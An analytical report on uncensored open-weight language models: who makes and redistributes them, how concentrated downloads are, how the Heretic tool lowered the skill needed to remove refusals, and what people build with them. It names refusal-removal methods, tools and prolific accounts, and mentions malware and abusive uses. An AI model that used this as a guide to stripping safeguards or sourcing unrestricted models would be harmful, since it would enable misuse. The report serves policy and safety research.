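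The remaining 389 or so accounts made the other half, at four or five originals each. Most producers publish once and a few publish a great deal, but neither group accounts for most of the originals. The 22 leading producers made less than a third of the originals.

The best-documented large producer, huihui-ai, made 192 of the originals, or 5.5%. 10a Labs also credits the creator of the Dolphin models with 1,566 repositories, but they can't all be in its dataset. The company says the ten largest accounts hold 45% of the models, or about 5,480, and the copies published by the three largest redistributors plus those 1,566 repositories would exceed that number.

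Uploads are more concentrated by original model family than by producer. Based on the company's percentages, Meta's Llama family and Alibaba's Qwen family each account for about 30% of the altered models. Chinese developers' models rose from 1% of new uploads in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and have since made up a little under half. If Meta or Alibaba stopped releasing weights, future uploads would probably change much more than if any single producer stopped uploading.

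### Compressed copies

The redistributor mradermacher published 2,905 of the 8,164 compressed copies that 10a Labs found, or 36%. Triangle104 published 936 (11%) and RichardErkhov 364 (4%), so the top three accounts published 52% of the total. The next two, mlx-community and tensorblock, published 4% between them. About a thousand other redistributors published the rest, averaging fewer than four copies each.

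The three accounts may not all be independent of each other. RichardErkhov describes itself as part of "Team mradermacher", and the two accounts together published 40% of the copies. If nothing else had changed, Triangle104's disappearance from Hugging Face would have raised mradermacher's share of the remaining copies from 36% to 40%, and the two accounts' combined share from 40% to 45%.

Economists measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of every participant's squared share. It equals 1 if one account does everything and approaches 0 if very many accounts each do a little. Based on the published figures, the index for copies is between 0.14 and 0.15, about what it would be if seven accounts each made an equal share of the copies.

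The index for originals can't be calculated exactly because 10a Labs doesn't list how many models each of the 22 leading producers made. If the 21 other than huihui-ai made equal numbers, the index would be about 0.007, equivalent to about 146 equal producers. The true figure must be higher, since they won't have made equal numbers. But even if one account had made everything credited to those 21, the index would be below 0.08. Copying is therefore clearly more concentrated than altering.

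Sokhansanj also found that mradermacher was the most active account, with 1,593 of the 8,608 repositories, or 18.5%. In the data from 10a Labs, its copies make up 24% of the models. The studies cover different periods and use different search terms, so the higher figure doesn't prove that the account's share grew.

### Downloads

Concentration is highest for downloads. In Sokhansanj's data, the top 5 accounts received 60.6% of the 43.1 million downloads, the top 10 received 76.8% and the top 20 received 85.8%. Those 20 accounts held 54% of the repositories. Their repositories averaged about 8,000 downloads each, compared with about 1,500 for those of the other 1,283 accounts.

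The largest account, mradermacher, gets many downloads mainly because it publishes so many models, not because each one is unusually popular. It had over 9.2 million downloads, or 21.5% of the total, which is roughly 5,800 per repository. The average across the whole dataset was about 5,000, or 5,500 excluding repositories with no download figures.

Sokhansanj suggests that the concentration reflects the expertise and resources needed to produce reliable uncensored models, and users' preference for accounts with an established reputation. The point about reputation is plausible, but the one about expertise doesn't follow, because the most active account mostly converts models that other people altered. Downloads can be concentrated among a few accounts that convert models even if thousands of people can remove refusals.

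The download totals also accumulate over time, which favors accounts that started early. TheBloke, one of the top 20, was known for compressed versions of both ordinary and altered models. It had become less active by the time of the study, but its old downloads still count. A ranking by the previous month's downloads might look quite different.

The study's figures for compressed models are hard to reconcile with mradermacher's total. Sokhansanj reports that compressed models received only 10.1% of the downloads, and that those in the GGUF format received 2.76 million. But all seven of the mradermacher models chosen for the study's compliance test have GGUF in their names, and the account alone had more than three times as many downloads as the reported GGUF total. The two figures can't both be complete counts of the same thing. Sokhansanj inferred the format from labels, which are often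 missing, and left a third of the repositories out of that analysis. The account totals are more reliable because they don't depend on those labels. The 10.1% is therefore weak evidence for Sokhansanj's conclusion that people mostly use uncompressed models.

The ranking is different again when measured by software projects. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and 499 of them (30%) rely on the Dolphin family. Only 109 (7%) rely on huihui-ai's models, but those projects have 4,264 (37%) of the roughly 11,600 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. 10a Labs found many of these projects by searching for 59 terms based on model names, so it probably missed some that use obscure models.

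Lin and colleagues studied 52 commercial and free web applications. The most common model was MythoMax-L2-13b, a role-play model used by 18 of them, and the next most common was used by ten. A few models therefore dominate in both studies, but the leading models differ.

### A percentage that changed its meaning

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* says in its abstract that the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of downloads, but the body of the article gives that share to the top five providers. Five percent of the 1,303 accounts is about 65. The top 20 alone account for 85.8% of downloads, so the top 65 must account for at least that much, and "over 60%" is true of them but far too low.

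The slip was already in the abstract of the September 2025 preprint, which 10a Labs cites. 10a Labs then changed the meaning further by reporting that the top 5% of producers account for 60% of the uncensored *models* in Sokhansanj's study, when the figure is about downloads. It also calls the accounts "producers", although many only convert models.

Five accounts received 60.6% of the downloads recorded in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The article does not give the share of models held by the top 5% of accounts, but it must be at least 54%, since the 20 most downloaded accounts alone hold that much. The journal published a two-page correction on 14 January 2026, so anyone quoting the article's percentages should check them against it.

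### huihui-ai's reach and what a deletion leaves behind

Other accounts have published about 1,800 compressed copies of huihui-ai's 192 originals, or about 9.4 per original, according to 10a Labs. The average is 2.4 across all producers and about 1.9 without huihui-ai. huihui-ai made 5.5% of the originals, but 22% of the copies are of its models.

The number of copies per original varies widely around these averages. The model that Dolphin made with Venice.ai has 73, so many other originals must have one copy or none. A takedown would most completely remove the originals with no copies, but 10a Labs doesn't say how many there are.

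A copy's page names the original in its "base model" field, but the copy would still run if the original were deleted, because each repository holds its own complete set of files. If Hugging Face deleted only huihui-ai's 192 originals, about 90% of the repositories that carry its alterations would remain. Where a copy's page only linked to the original model card, users would keep the model but lose huihui-ai's warnings and stated reason.

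Copies weaken a producer's control even while the original is still online. Sokhansanj notes that third-party hosts don't necessarily require the login that the original host requires.

Deletion would still remove something useful. Sokhansanj argues that retraining, direct weight editing and merging work much less well on models that are already compressed. If so, a compressed copy is good enough for running the model but a poor starting point for modifying it further. Sokhansanj didn't test this, and another producer could often start again from the developer's own release.

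Deleting files from Hugging Face also leaves the copies on other platforms. Lin and colleagues found 2,473 on OpenCSG, 1,670 on ModelScope, and a total of 162 on Kaggle, John Snow Labs and WiseModel. Sokhansanj writes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, but the restrictions seem to have been incomplete in mid-2025, given how many Lin and colleagues found there. Some of those may be ordinary models that they count as uncensored. OpenCSG and WiseModel told the researchers that they would use the findings to improve their services.

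10a Labs concludes that redistribution is the most concentrated stage of the supply, so changes at a few redistributors would affect more models than the same changes at a few producers. The repository counts support this for existing files. Removing mradermacher's uncensored copies would take down 2,905 repositories, compared with 192 for huihui-ai's originals.

Keeping those models unavailable would be harder. The originals would still be online, other redistributors could convert them again, and Hugging Face offers its own GGUF conversion service. Closing whole accounts would also remove many ordinary models, including most of RichardErkhov's and, by 10a Labs' estimate, about a fifth of mradermacher's.

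10a Labs records that the models from Triangle104, a large redistributor, are gone from Hugging Face, but says that the account's 936 copies persist elsewhere. Other accounts' copies of the same models may remain, as may files that people had already downloaded. 10a Labs counts neither, so the case doesn't show how much of the supply survived the account's disappearance.

Sokhansanj draws a milder conclusion. Because so few accounts are responsible for most downloads, somebody could at least talk to them and encourage shared rules. That seems practical for 20 accounts, but much less so for the 1,055 producers. A redistributor who agreed to stop copying the most dangerous models would make them less convenient to use, even if anyone could still convert them.

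### How the searches could distort the results

Keyword searches find accounts that advertise their models as uncensored. All three studies may miss someone who merges models and gives an altered one a name that doesn't reveal the change, while Triangle104, which picked models partly for words such as "uncensored", would be easy to find. Compressed copies usually keep the original's name, so a search that finds an original will probably find its copies too.

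Sokhansanj uses "roleplay" as a term for counting uncensored models, which overstates the importance of accounts that convert many role-play models. The effect on the top 20's share is hard to guess because the count also includes small role-play creators. Finding out would require a new count without the role-play terms.

The full crawls by 10a Labs exaggerate the leading producers' share, because the company could find unlabeled models from the 15 prolific producers but not from unknown hobbyists. It doesn't say how many originals it found only through the crawls. If the crawls supplied a quarter of the top 22's originals, removing those would lower the top 22's share from 31% to about 25%. The crawls are therefore unlikely to have created the long tail of small producers, and may have made it look shorter than it is.

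Errors in the unchecked sorting of originals from copies could matter more. GPT-5 judged from a repository's public information whether the uploader had altered a model or only copied it, and 21% of the supposed originals have no indication of how the model was altered. If many of these are really copies, there are fewer producers than 10a Labs reports.

Lin and colleagues tested this kind of sorting on models they had already labeled by hand. Keyword matching correctly separated uncensored models from others 74% of the time, compared with 85% for Llama 3.3 using the same public descriptions and 99% for the team's own method. GPT-5 is a stronger model than Llama 3.3, but 10a Labs also gave it a harder task, with five categories instead of two. Even a 10% error rate could mean that hundreds of originals were mislabeled as copies, or the reverse. But unless the errors fell mostly on a few accounts,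 they could hardly close the gap between the top three redistributors' 52% and the top 22 producers' 31%.

Lin and colleagues' totals include developers' original releases that lack safeguards, so their download total can't be used to measure demand for uncensored derivatives. Seven of their ten most downloaded "uncensored" models are ordinary releases, not altered to remove refusals, from Mistral AI and EleutherAI, a research group that published some of the first large open models. These seven had 72.6 million downloads, about 40% of the roughly 179 million total implied by the average of 15,461 downloads per model.

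Counting accounts is also an imperfect way to count people. The group behind Dolphin has published under several names, which can make the work look more spread out than it is. It can also look more concentrated than it is, because the many members of mlx-community share one name.

### Comparison with the rest of Hugging Face

A few accounts also dominate downloads across Hugging Face as a whole, though less strongly. *Economies of Open Intelligence* used the company's internal records to study 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models. The comparison below adds up the shares it lists for the leading developers.

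| Downloads of | Top 5 accounts | Top 10 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored models, to September 2025 | 60.6% | 76.8% |
| All models, June 2020 to August 2025 | 26.5% | 41.5% |
| All models created from August 2024 to August 2025 | 39.6% | 53.4% |

Uncensored models look considerably more concentrated, partly because the studies count downloads differently. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts one download per user per day and, for the all-time figures, ignores downloads of models more than a year old. It does so because automatic software keeps downloading some old models that hardly anyone uses. For example, one popular program for running models downloads a small model from Meta whenever its developers test the program. Sokhansanj had only the public totals, which include repeat downloads and all downloads of old models.

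A small field also tends to have a higher top-five share, because five accounts are a larger fraction of 1,303 than of all the developers on Hugging Face. Downloads across the site were much more concentrated when it was smaller. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of them. A fairer comparison would use another specialty of about the same size, such as medical or legal models, and count its downloads in the same way.

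Redistributors are prominent among models in general, not only uncensored ones. Among all models created in the year to August 2025, the account with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for home use. It had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. mradermacher's share of uncensored downloads is somewhat higher, at 21.5%. Most people who run a model at home need a smaller version of it, and a few accounts have automated the production of these versions for both censored and uncensored models.

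## How much skill the creators need

Five accounts received about three fifths of the downloads of uncensored models, and Sokhansanj infers from this that making reliable ones takes expertise and resources. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs argues almost the opposite, that a single tool, Heretic, enabled hundreds of new people to make uncensored models starting in November 2025.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sokhansanj measured whose models people download, using data that end in September 2025, two months before the first models made with Heretic. 10a Labs counted who makes the models. The studies still lead to different expectations. If the work takes rare skill, a few people matter a great deal and most others who try will fail, whereas if a tool supplies the skill, almost anyone with a suitable computer can replace a maker who stops.

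### Other reasons for concentrated downloads

Downloads would concentrate on expert makers' models if those models were better and users could tell. Reputation and visibility could also concentrate downloads. Hugging Face lets users sort models by downloads or likes, so models that are already popular are easier to find. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most popular 10% of 66,909 models with the least popular 80%. The popular models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers.

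The researchers then trained software to predict popularity from 31 features of a repository. Given one model with many downloads and one with few, it ranked the first higher about 86% of the time. None of the features measures how well a model works, so popularity is fairly predictable without that information. Quality may still matter, because a careful maker might both write a longer model card and build a better model.

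Publishing early also helps, and not only in all-time download totals like Sokhansanj's. Wu and colleagues counted only the previous month's downloads, but they still left out models less than six months old because new models haven't had time to gather stable downloads or likes.

Downloads are also very unequal among text-classification models, which sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews, and have no refusals to remove. *Adversarial Robustness of Open-source Text Classification Models and Fine-Tuning Chains* (2024) found that 20 of the 45,588 such models on Hugging Face received 86.1% of the downloads. Sokhansanj's similar figure of 85.8% is for the top 20 accounts rather than models, so the closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence. But the inequality among text-classification models shows that steep inequality on the site can be explained without reference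 to removing refusals.

The converter with the most downloads, mradermacher, does benefit from other people's computers. On the card for *Semancer 27B i1 GGUF*, it thanks a company for the use of its servers and another account, nicoboss, for access to a "private supercomputer". That access let mradermacher make many more copies at higher quality.

Skill at altering models seems to matter less. According to its profile, the nicoboss account belongs to the mradermacher team, and it lists altered models of up to about 70 billion weights. The models at the top of the list have fewer than 100 downloads each. This is only one account, and Hugging Face's listings count only recent downloads, but the low counts are the opposite of what one would expect if more skilled creators got more downloads.

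### The skill each kind of work takes

Inventing or automating a method takes the most skill. Arditi and colleagues had to find out how a model represents refusal before anyone could edit it out. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann then turned this research into Heretic, a program that searches for suitable settings automatically. Other people at this level include TrevorJS, who built a further method on top of Heretic, and jwest33, who published a model made with a new tool. huihui-ai comes close, having released its own code for a method researchers had already described.

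Retraining takes different skills, because the maker has to collect example conversations, decide which answers count as refusals, run the training and notice when the training has damaged the model. Hartford, Drummer and Pygmalion worked this way, and SicariusSicariiStuff has done so since January 2024. Perplexity retrained on a larger scale for R1 1776.

The computing needed to uncensor a model can be cheap. Sokhansanj cites one team that removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200, and another that retrained Llama 2 in about an hour on a consumer graphics card. Both were research teams, though, and low computing costs don't mean that a beginner would have known how to do it.

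Running a finished tool takes much less skill. Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing a model's safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab. According to the report that Michigan Public carried, Heretic can do it in as little as a few minutes. The account MuXodious used Heretic on models from 72 families in 79 days. That takes persistence and computing time, but the uploads don't show whether MuXodious could have altered a model without the tool.

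Schwartz also said that a laptop costing about $400 is enough. This is plausible for a small model but not for the largest ones. The uploader of *MiniMax M3 heretic* writes that such models take "significant time, work and compute", and asks for money that could go towards renting more powerful machines. The uploader sells access to the model, so they have a reason to stress the effort. Still, renting those machines costs money, which limits who can alter a large model even when the software is free.

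Converting files requires no knowledge of refusals, but doing it thousands of times without mistakes is hard. mradermacher has partly automated this work, and tensorblock, a three-person service, has automated it too. Judging by the copies they published, Triangle104 and RichardErkhov also convert files.

Merging is hard to place in this order, because someone who merges models can use ones that other people altered but has to choose ones that work well together. darkc0de published the merge that complied most often in Sokhansanj's test, and later published a model under Heretic's own account. One person can do several of these jobs, as nicoboss does.

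People who only want to use an uncensored model don't need these skills. Robinson Labs takes requests for altered models, and Abliteration.ai sells access to them. Abliteration.ai's customers need no more skill than users of any other chatbot. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) describes the business as useful to security teams but also a new risk of misuse. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026) reports that the company launched the cheaper version in October 2026.

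### What happened when Heretic came out

Heretic's release is close to a natural experiment, because the tool appeared suddenly while the older methods stayed available. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic in October 2025 and 132 in November, or 55.5% of that month's originals. The share was 54% in early 2026.

The table compares the 22 months before the release with the four and a half months after it. 10a Labs gives the monthly totals for originals. The other rows are calculated from its figures, assuming Heretic's share was 54% throughout.

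| Monthly average | Before Heretic | After Heretic |
|---|---|---|
| All originals | About 89 | About 338 |
| Originals made with Heretic | 0 | About 183 |
| Originals made in other ways | About 89 | About 155 |
| New producers | About 29 | About 92 |

The number of known producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055. Heretic's users also published more models each, with an average of 4.6. The average was 3.5 for users of TransformerLens, a software library for studying models' internals, and 2.1 for people who retrained models on data without refusals. Of Heretic's users, 48.7% published only one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used retraining methods.

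That last difference is more impressive because Heretic's users had at most four and a half months to publish a second model, while some of those who retrained models had more than two years. But making a second model with Heretic takes little effort, so publishing one is weak evidence of commitment. The period is also too short to show whether Heretic's users will keep publishing once the novelty wears off.

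### How much of the rise was due to the tool

The number of originals made without Heretic rose too, by about three quarters, so something besides Heretic must have been encouraging people to alter models. The release of new models is a likely cause. Sokhansanj found that earlier jumps in uncensored models seemed to follow major releases from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral AI.

In Sokhansanj's data, production was already accelerating in late 2024, so the rate just before Heretic may well have been higher than the 22-month average of 89 a month. If so, the true increase was less than fourfold.

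Better labelling could account for part of the increase. askalgore's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-heretic* and trohrbaugh's *Hy3-heretic* have the same four tags in the same order: "heretic", "uncensored", "decensored" and "abliterated". The tool probably adds them automatically. A keyword search will find a model with those tags but may miss one that somebody altered by hand and gave an unrelated name.

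The number of Heretic users seems too small to support the claim that Heretic expanded the producer base from 640 to 1,055. If 54% of about 1,520 original models came from Heretic, its users made roughly 820 models. At 4.6 models each, that is about 180 accounts. The number of producers grew by about 415 over the same months, so even if all 180 were new, more than half of the new producers used something else.

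This calculation depends on labels, which 10a Labs lacked for about a fifth of the originals, so some of the unexplained newcomers may have used Heretic and removed its tags. But the published figures support a more modest claim than the company makes. Heretic greatly increased the number of models and brought in some newcomers, but many others started without it.

The tool's effect on how people work is much clearer. No known model was made with it in October 2025, but more than half of November's originals were. New base models could have drawn more people to the work, but they can't explain why so many chose this tool.

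### Where skill still makes a difference

Sokhansanj wrote of *reliable* uncensored models, and suppressing refusals is easier than doing so without side effects. Abliterlitics' comparison of 12 altered versions of one Google model shows how much the results can vary:

- TrevorJS's version complied with 85.8% of harmful prompts and lost 2 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Abliterlitics judged it the best compromise.
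- coder3101's version, made with a method from the same family as Heretic's, complied with 81.0%. It had the best mathematics score of any version but lost 16.9 points on a test of recognizing sarcasm.
- jwest33's version complied with 78.0% and kept its abilities largely intact.

Another version lost 14.3 points on a test of truthfulness and got stuck in a loop while reasoning 24% of the time.

TrevorJS's extra work seems to have helped mostly by limiting damage to the model. Compliance was less than 5 percentage points higher than in coder3101's version. Users who only want an answer to a forbidden question may not notice the difference, but it gives anyone who wants a dependable assistant good reason to look for an expert maker.

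Even an experienced creator's alterations can have side effects. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* compared a Google model and an Alibaba model with copies altered by huihui-ai, one of the most prolific producers. In a task where the models bet on whether something would go up, the altered copies bet on a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's model and 7.4 for Alibaba's. They also used fewer words expressing uncertainty when they criticized their own answers. The alteration made Google's model less confident and Alibaba's more confident.

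The study tested only huihui-ai's models, so it can't show whether a more careful maker would have avoided these changes or whether the method itself causes them. Either way, a count of refusals on a model card wouldn't reveal them.

If users could recognize quality, the producers with the most downloads should be the ones whose models comply often and lose little ability. Running tests like Abliterlitics' on many producers' models and comparing the results with download counts could settle whether this is true. Sokhansanj tested compliance and counted downloads but didn't compare the two.

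### How far the work depends on a few tool authors

More than half of the new originals in early 2026 were made with Heretic, so its author, Weidmann, had far more influence on the supply than any single uploader. But people can use Heretic without Weidmann's day-to-day involvement, because they can copy its code from GitHub and run it on their own computers. Weidmann also told NPR about working to keep Heretic available even if Hugging Face removed abliterated models.

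Weidmann ended the project and died in late November 2026, and others have continued it.

Creators had existing tools to build on. Heretic's organization on Hugging Face offers membership to people who have contributed code, so knowledge of the program was never confined to one person. TrevorJS's method already used Heretic as a component. Creators also have alternatives to Heretic. Even after its release, other methods produced about 155 originals a month, more than the monthly average for all methods before the release.

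People who can only run a finished program depend even more on others when developers release models with an unfamiliar design, because they have to wait until somebody updates the program. Sokhansanj found that the share of uncensored models based on Microsoft's Phi family fell from 3.5% to 1.4% after March 2025, though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. One explanation is that Phi's refusals are harder to remove, though makers may also have lost interest in Phi. If Phi's refusals are the reason, hobbyists had reached the limit of their methods, and only someone with much more skill could develop better ones.

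A developer who made refusals harder to remove would therefore stop most uploaders at first, but they could resume once a single capable person solved the problem and published a tool.

### What the uploaders' skill says about attackers

A few skilled people have reduced the skill that everyone else needs to publish an uncensored model. The typical uploader copies a model or runs a tool that does the difficult part, and probably couldn't have invented any of the methods.

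The surveys cover only published models, so this typical uploader may not resemble the most dangerous users. Someone who alters a model to commit a crime has no reason to publish it.

An attacker also doesn't need to know how to alter models. 10a Labs describes one GitHub user who built two hacking tools on a Dolphin model by adding instructions and an interface, without changing the model further. Among the GitHub projects the company studied, 43% mention Ollama in their documentation and only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face, so their builders seem to prefer whatever is easiest to install. The number of new projects started to climb in mid-2025, months before Heretic existed, so these builders already had enough models to work with when easier alteration gave them more to choose from.

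A capable attacker adds knowledge of the target and of how to combine tools. Sokhansanj cites a team that showed how someone could develop ransomware by using an uncensored model together with a more capable one that still had its safeguards. That person could use an uncensored model made by someone else, even if it wasn't the best available.

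## Whether the stated reasons show what the models are for

Most of the evidence about what the makers want the models for is in their own words, and Lin and colleagues made the largest count of those words. Uploaders had given the models in their study 1,167 different tags. The team picked out 61 that describe a function, sorted these into ten types, and searched the tags and descriptions of all 11,598 models for them. They found a function for 96.84% of the models. When they checked 100 models by hand, the results were right for 93.

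| Declared function | Models | Share of all models |
|---|---|---|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 | 43.6% |
| Adult role-play | 3,446 | 29.7% |
| Sexual content | 2,411 | 20.8% |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 | 20.4% |
| Violent content | 832 | 7.2% |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 | 7.0% |
| Offensive security | 413 | 3.6% |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 | 3.4% |
| Hateful and insulting speech | 238 | 2.1% |
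| Self-harm and mental health | 237 | 2.0% |

The rows add up to 16,199 because 2,915 models appear in more than one row. One model, SpydazWeb AI, had training data for coding, adult role-play and medical questions, among much else. Because of this overlap, the three sexual rows together could cover anywhere from 3,446 to 8,226 models. Lin and colleagues do give a combined figure of 1,390 models, or 12%, for coding, security and medicine.

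Uploaders mention sex and fiction far more often than professional work. The gap is probably smaller among uncensored models in general, because the team found many of the models it studied by searching for words such as "NSFW" and "lewd".

### What the categories can't show

Makers can publish models with the same function for different reasons. Someone might upload a role-play model to attract donations, to please friends, or because they wanted one themselves. The table's categories also came from tags about functions, so it has no row for research, privacy, political censorship or ownership. Hartford's four arguments couldn't have appeared in it, no matter how many makers agree with them.

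The largest row, with 5,056 models, only repeats that a model is uncensored. At most 2,915 of these models can have a second declared function, so at least 2,141 have no other. The search found nothing for roughly 370 more models. Including those, between 22% and 47% of all the models have no particular declared function.

Lin and colleagues call all ten types "malicious functionalities", including medical advice, but they give a more innocent explanation for the professional models. Ordinary models often refuse questions about coding, medicine and security because these involve sensitive knowledge, so developers made models that would answer. The row for self-harm also covers mental health, so it could include a model meant to comfort people. The team's examples of offensive security include WhiteRabbitNeo, which its sponsor promotes to penetration testers. The table is a reasonable guide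 to the words uploaders use, but it can't show how many uploaders mean harm.

### Repositories and accounts

About 75% of the models Lin and colleagues counted are compressed copies of other models. A copy usually keeps the original's name and tags, so one maker's wording can be counted many times. If copies make up the same share of every category, only about 880 of the 3,446 adult role-play models are not copies.

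huihui-ai shows how large the effect can be. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* credits the account with 192 originals, which other accounts had turned into about 1,800 copies. Suppose that every copy keeps huihui-ai's sentence recommending the model for research. Suppose also that 300 other people each publish one model for writing fiction, and that each of those models gets 1.9 copies, the average for producers other than huihui-ai. Each reason would then appear this often:

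| What is counted | Research | Fiction | Share for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 1,992 | 870 | 70% |
| Originals | 192 | 300 | 39% |
| Accounts that altered a model | 1 | 300 | 0.3% |

The 300 fiction writers are invented, but huihui-ai's totals are real. Counting repositories would make research look like the main reason for uncensoring models when only one account had given that reason.

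Counting repositories works for some questions, such as which reasons a person browsing Hugging Face is likely to read, but researchers would have to count accounts to learn what the models' makers think.

### Copied text, silence and disclaimers

The person who uploads a model may not have written its card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), a study of software that reorganises model cards, excluded the cards of all derivative models to keep only original text, because these cards often extend the base model's card. This left 176 of the 993 cards collected. In one of the study's examples, the card for a compressed version of Meta's Llama 2 combines text about the original model with text about the compressed one. The card for a compressed uncensored model can contain text by the company that trained the model, the person who removed the refusals, and the person who compressed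 it. A keyword search attributes all of this text to the last uploader.

Stated reasons can also be lost as people derive one model from another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that model cards tend to get shorter with each derivation, and that templates and automatically generated text become more common. Less popular models also tend to have worse cards. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which documentation for the 1,000 most-downloaded models scored higher than documentation for the bottom 1,000. We therefore know most about the reasons of popular producers, although 61% of producers have published only one original and many of them are probably obscure.

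A blank model card isn't a sign of bad intent, since a hobbyist might not bother to fill it in and a fraudster might not want to explain what the model is for.

Many of the cards that do have text include disclaimers, mainly to protect the uploader from blame. Disclaimers are so common that they contributed to an error in the software Lin and colleagues built to find uncensored models. It labelled Meta's Llama-3.2-1B as uncensored partly because the card warns about risky output, although Meta had trained that model for safety. If a large company and an anonymous uploader both give such warnings, we can't use them to tell which of the two expects misuse.

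A licence can be better evidence of what a model is for than a warning, because it states what the uploader permits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that most of the 500 most-downloaded models have standard licences, often permissive ones, with no added rules about use. If a maker recommends a model for research but attaches a licence that allows any use, the recommendation is only a suggestion. The licence is weaker evidence if the maker just kept the original developer's.

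### A count of reasons by account

No published study seems to have classified makers' stated reasons account by account. 10a Labs says it covers the motivations of key actors, but it mostly reports their behavior, such as which base models and tools they use. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* infers a "likely intention" to weaken safeguards from words in the models' names, tags and cards. Lee and colleagues did classify people's reasons, but those people were discussing models on a forum and may never have published one.

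The study would be feasible. Sokhansanj has published the code and data behind *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, so researchers could take the list of accounts from there and remove those that only convert files. They could then include all 22 of the most prolific producers, along with 200 accounts drawn at random from those with a single original and 200 from those in between. A random sample of 200 is enough to estimate how common a reason is to within about 7 percentage points.

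For each account, the researchers would read the profile and the cards of its earliest, newest and most-downloaded original models, since a maker's emphasis can change, as DavidAU's seems to have. They would delete any passages a card shares with the base model's card, then label four things separately: why the maker published the model, what it does, what the maker warns about, and whether the maker gave no reason. An account could have several reasons. A group that openly publishes under several names would count once, and the researchers wouldn't need to identify anyone.

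Two people should label the cards independently. Lin and colleagues did this when they sorted models by the method used to make them, and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Reasons are harder to classify than methods, so a lower score would not be surprising. A single labeller, as in the study by Lee and colleagues, works well for identifying which views exist but less well for measuring how common they are.

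### What developers say in interviews

Even a careful study of model cards would cover only what makers are willing to write in public. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed 17 developers from 14 open-model projects, usually for 30 to 60 minutes. The projects ranged from Meta's Llama to a volunteer effort to collect data in African languages.

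Some of the developers' reasons resemble Hartford's. They wanted more people to have access to AI, and models that reflect languages and cultures the big companies neglect. A Thai team wanted a model that understood the nuances of its culture. That is close to Hartford's complaint about American values, but the team addressed it by teaching a model more Thai, without having to remove its refusals.

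Other reasons were about reputation and money, which makers of uncensored models seldom discuss in their model cards. A second developer on the Thai project said nobody knows how good a model is if its owner keeps it private. A Chinese research institute found that open releases helped it hire people who might otherwise have gone to companies. Academics gain citations from open work.

Makers of uncensored models may well care about reputation too, since several ask for likes and followers. But the interviews can't show this, because Linåker and colleagues deliberately chose projects beyond hobby level, and none of the 14 exists to remove refusals. An anonymous uploader earns a reputation only for a username, whereas an employee of a national AI institute can put a model on a CV. The interviewees also had reasons to sound public-spirited, because they had employers and funders to think about.

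Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research in which open-source developers' belief that technology is neutral outweighed their concern about how people might use it. Weidmann's description of AI models as tools fits that pattern. Interviews with people who make uncensored models could show how many share this belief, and how many adopted it only after people criticised their models.

### What people build with the models

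Applications give some evidence of use that doesn't depend on the makers' word. Two teams have looked for them.

| Where | Counted by | Number found | Number the team calls malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web services | Lin and colleagues | 52 | 43 |
| GitHub projects | Lin and colleagues | 229 | 14 |
| GitHub projects | 10a Labs | 1,643 | 411 |
| Listings on three underground forums | Lin and colleagues | 32 | No separate count |

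Lin and colleagues started from 853 web services in AI directories and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They could identify the models behind only 65 of those, so the 52 confirmed cases are a minimum. Of the 52, 37 offered adult role-play, 15 uncensored chat, 10 help with hacking or malicious code, and 8 adult storytelling. Some offered more than one.

Of these 52 services, 43 are malicious if adult fiction counts as malicious, but only 10 are if the term covers just hacking and malicious code. Neither figure is satisfactory, because 29 of the 37 role-play services included characters that people could use for sexual role-play about children.

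The two GitHub counts give different shares of malicious projects. Lin and colleagues had two security professionals read 1,045 projects over seven days. They found 229 that used an uncensored model and judged most of them benign. They called 14 of the 229 malicious, about 6%, and all 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling. 10a Labs, using data up to March 2026, classified 25% of its 1,643 projects as explicitly malicious. It found 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators.

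Part of the difference may be real growth, since 10a Labs collected its data months later. But the two teams also sorted projects differently. 10a Labs labeled every project either "explicitly malicious" or "ambiguous", with no group for harmless ones. Tools for processing documents made up 16% of the projects, and many of them must have been among the 75% labeled ambiguous, so that 75% isn't a measure of suspicion.

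The malicious 25% is uncertain too. As with the models, no human checked how the software was sorted. The definition of malicious covers hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that exploits the absence of safeguards, which might include some lawful erotica. At least 145 of the 411 projects labelled malicious are neither cybersecurity tools nor malware generators. The number of projects is also weak evidence of how many people use them. The 1,643 projects average about seven stars each.

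Earlier research had linked the three underground forums to malicious AI tools. Twenty of the 32 listings promoted an application, and the rest mostly shared instructions. Together, the listings mentioned 61 uncensored models, about half a percent of those the team had identified. The listings are good evidence that criminals are interested in these models, but weaker evidence of what the advertised tools can do, since the sellers may exaggerate to attract customers.

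Most use probably leaves no public trace. When Sokhansanj checked the marketplace OpenRouter in October 2025, only one of its 529 models was uncensored, so hosting companies could have seen little of the demand. The evidence about home use is mostly anecdotal. NPR, for example, reported that several users on X said they had used abliterated models to make pornography. Samuel Hunter, the counterterrorism researcher, suggested that police might use an altered model to simulate attacks.

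### How well declared functions match use

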